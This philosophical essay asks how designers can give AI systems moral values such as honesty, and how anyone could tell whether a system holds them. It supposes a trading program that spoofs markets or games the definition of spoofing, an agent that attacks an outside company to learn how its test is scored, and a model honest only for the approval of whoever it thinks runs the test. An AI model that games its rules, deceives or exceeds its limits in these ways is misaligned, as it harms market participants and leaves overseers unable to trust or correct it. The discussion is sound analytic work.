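Designers can give a machine a moral value as one of its goals, as a constraint, or as something to learn. The difference shows when the value conflicts with the machine's task. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes a trading program whose task of making a profit conflicts with honesty. The program could make money by spoofing, which means placing large orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they go through.

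Suppose the designers make honesty a goal by giving the program 1 point for every $1,000 of profit and taking away 50 points for every deceptive order. The program will pass up a deceptive order that would bring in $40,000 but place one that would bring in $60,000. A larger penalty only raises the profit at which it will deceive. If the goal is honest trading in the market as a whole, the program may also deceive people once to drive out ten other spoofers, as the editor would if she promoted truthfulness instead of respecting it.

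If honesty is a constraint, whether as an absolute priority or as a filter on the options, the size of the profit no longer matters. The designers must define exactly what a deceptive order is, and the program will look for the most profitable action their definition leaves out. If they define spoofing as cancelling an order within a second, the program may learn to wait two seconds. Gabriel notes that the most promising technical approach requires designers to specify the constraints fully in advance, and even then systems tend to respect them only approximately. He thinks it may be difficult to guarantee that a system built mainly to optimise something will respect people's rights.

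Designers can avoid writing a definition by having the program learn from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes a person's behaviour and infers what reward they are pursuing. But if it observes traders who spoof whenever they can get away with it, it will learn to value profit and caution. Gabriel argues that such methods still require moral judgment, because somebody has to decide whom the machine should learn from, and what people do doesn't settle what they ought to do.

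Much of what people value never shows in their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. He thinks a machine could infer this from other things he values, such as his health. This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but designers would still have to choose how the machine treats the values it learns. When honesty and profit conflict, it could weigh one against the other or treat honesty as a limit on what it may do. Learning may only make the machine's behaviour harder for designers to predict.

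Swoboda and Lauwaert report that agents behave more ethically in text-based games when designers give them a computational model of morality. They examine two methods, which they call artificial conscience and ethical prompting, and use the result to argue that technology isn't always value-neutral. On their account, a value is something that ranks options and motivates choices, so an agent can embody honesty if honesty affects how it ranks its options. This definition seems reasonable, but it also covers an agent that is honest only to avoid a penalty.

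Machine-learning researchers also build "autotelic agents", which set their own goals. Jacko uses the word "autotelic" differently, for values that an agent holds for their own sake. A robot might set itself the goal of stacking blocks, practise until it succeeds, and drop the goal the next day, having valued stacking only as a way to improve its skills.

### A constitution for a virtuous machine

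Designers can also state a language model's values in ordinary prose, in a document often called a constitution. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes one based on the first four books of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. This constitution is unusually clear about what should matter for its own sake. The "virtuous agent" is to prioritize its own rational virtue, which involves respect for truth and integrity. Assisting humans is "commendable insofar as it is conducive to exercising those virtues".

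The helpfulness that users want therefore has only conditional value. This is an advantage because a model that valued pleasing people above everything might flatter them or help them do harm. The constitution tells the model to judge every instruction instead of treating it as a command, to give reasons when it refuses, and to avoid manipulative language. But the model has the wrong motive if it helps a frightened patient understand her diagnosis mainly to exercise its own excellence. Someone who values another person for her own sake helps her because she needs it. An Aristotelian could reply that a virtuous agent does the same, and that caring about the patient is part of the virtue and not a means to it, though the preamble would be better if it made this explicit.

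The constitution also says that requests, incentives, popularity and efficiency must never override reasoned evaluation of what is fitting, truthful and good. This doesn't limit what the evaluation may conclude. If the model concludes that one lie would do a great deal of good, nothing in this article forbids the lie, whereas a moral constraint would forbid it however good the reasoning seemed. So the article protects people only if the model reasons well, and a designer who doubts that it will do so will want some limits that the model isn't supposed to reconsider.

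### Why behaviour rarely reveals final values

Writing down that a model should value truth for its own sake doesn't mean that it will, and it is hard to find out by watching it. De Font-Reaulx explains a similar difficulty about people. Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. An observer who represents her values with a utility function can record that she prefers being vaccinated, and by how much, but not that she prefers it *because* of the flu. He proposes a formula that keeps the two kinds of value apart:

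*V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)*

Here *V(o)* is the total value of an outcome *o* to a person, and *r(o)* is the value *o* has for her apart from its effects. Each *Impact* is the difference she expects *o* to make to another outcome she cares about.

Suppose that Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks that vaccination would cut her risk from 20 percent to 5 percent. The impact of being vaccinated is then −5 − (−20), or 15. Nora is already immune but thinks that joining in a vaccination campaign is worth 15 for its own sake. Omar is immune too and agrees with Nora, but only as long as the vaccine works. These figures are invented:

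| | Value of being vaccinated | Value if the vaccine stops working | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam | 15 | 0 | Instrumental |
| Nora | 15 | 15 | Final |
| Omar | 15 | 0 | Final, on condition that it is useful |

All three make the same choices while the vaccine works. If it stops working, Nora keeps getting vaccinated, but Miriam and Omar stop. Miriam's and Omar's choices still match because Omar's attitude to vaccination resembles the frying pan owner's attitude to her pan.

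The same difficulty arises for a language model. Suppose researchers ask a model to choose one outcome from each of thousands of pairs and fit a utility function to its answers. If the choices are transitive, and stay the same when the questions are reworded or reordered, the model has a stable ranking, at least in that setting. But the ranking doesn't show whether the model values honesty for its own sake or because honest answers earned approval in training. It also doesn't show that the model would act on the ranking when given a task.

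Not everyone agrees that every such model has goals. Dung reports an argument that systems trained only by supervised learning, that is, on labelled examples, can't have any. He adds that commercial language models also go through reinforcement learning, and suggests that the reward function seems to determine the final goal of a system trained that way. I doubt that the reward alone determines the goal. If parents praise a child for sharing, the same praise may lead her to value sharing, praise, or her parents' company.

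Even flagrant misconduct would be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent taking a test of its hacking skills attacks an outside company to find out how the test is scored. The attack would show that the agent can exceed the limits people have set when pursuing an aim connected with its task. It would leave open whether the agent valued a high score for its own sake, and whether it held any value that counted against the attack but was outweighed by the task.

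Looking inside a machine, instead of relying on its behavior, would help show what it values. But *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) lists how a system's physical or computational structure determines its values among the unsolved philosophical problems. Experimenters can still test a machine's honesty in a way they can't test a shopkeeper's, by running copies of the same system many times and removing one benefit of honesty in each run. If the system stays honest throughout, it is less likely to value honesty only for those benefits. It might still be honest for some benefit that nobody thought to remove, such as the approval of whoever it believes is running the test.
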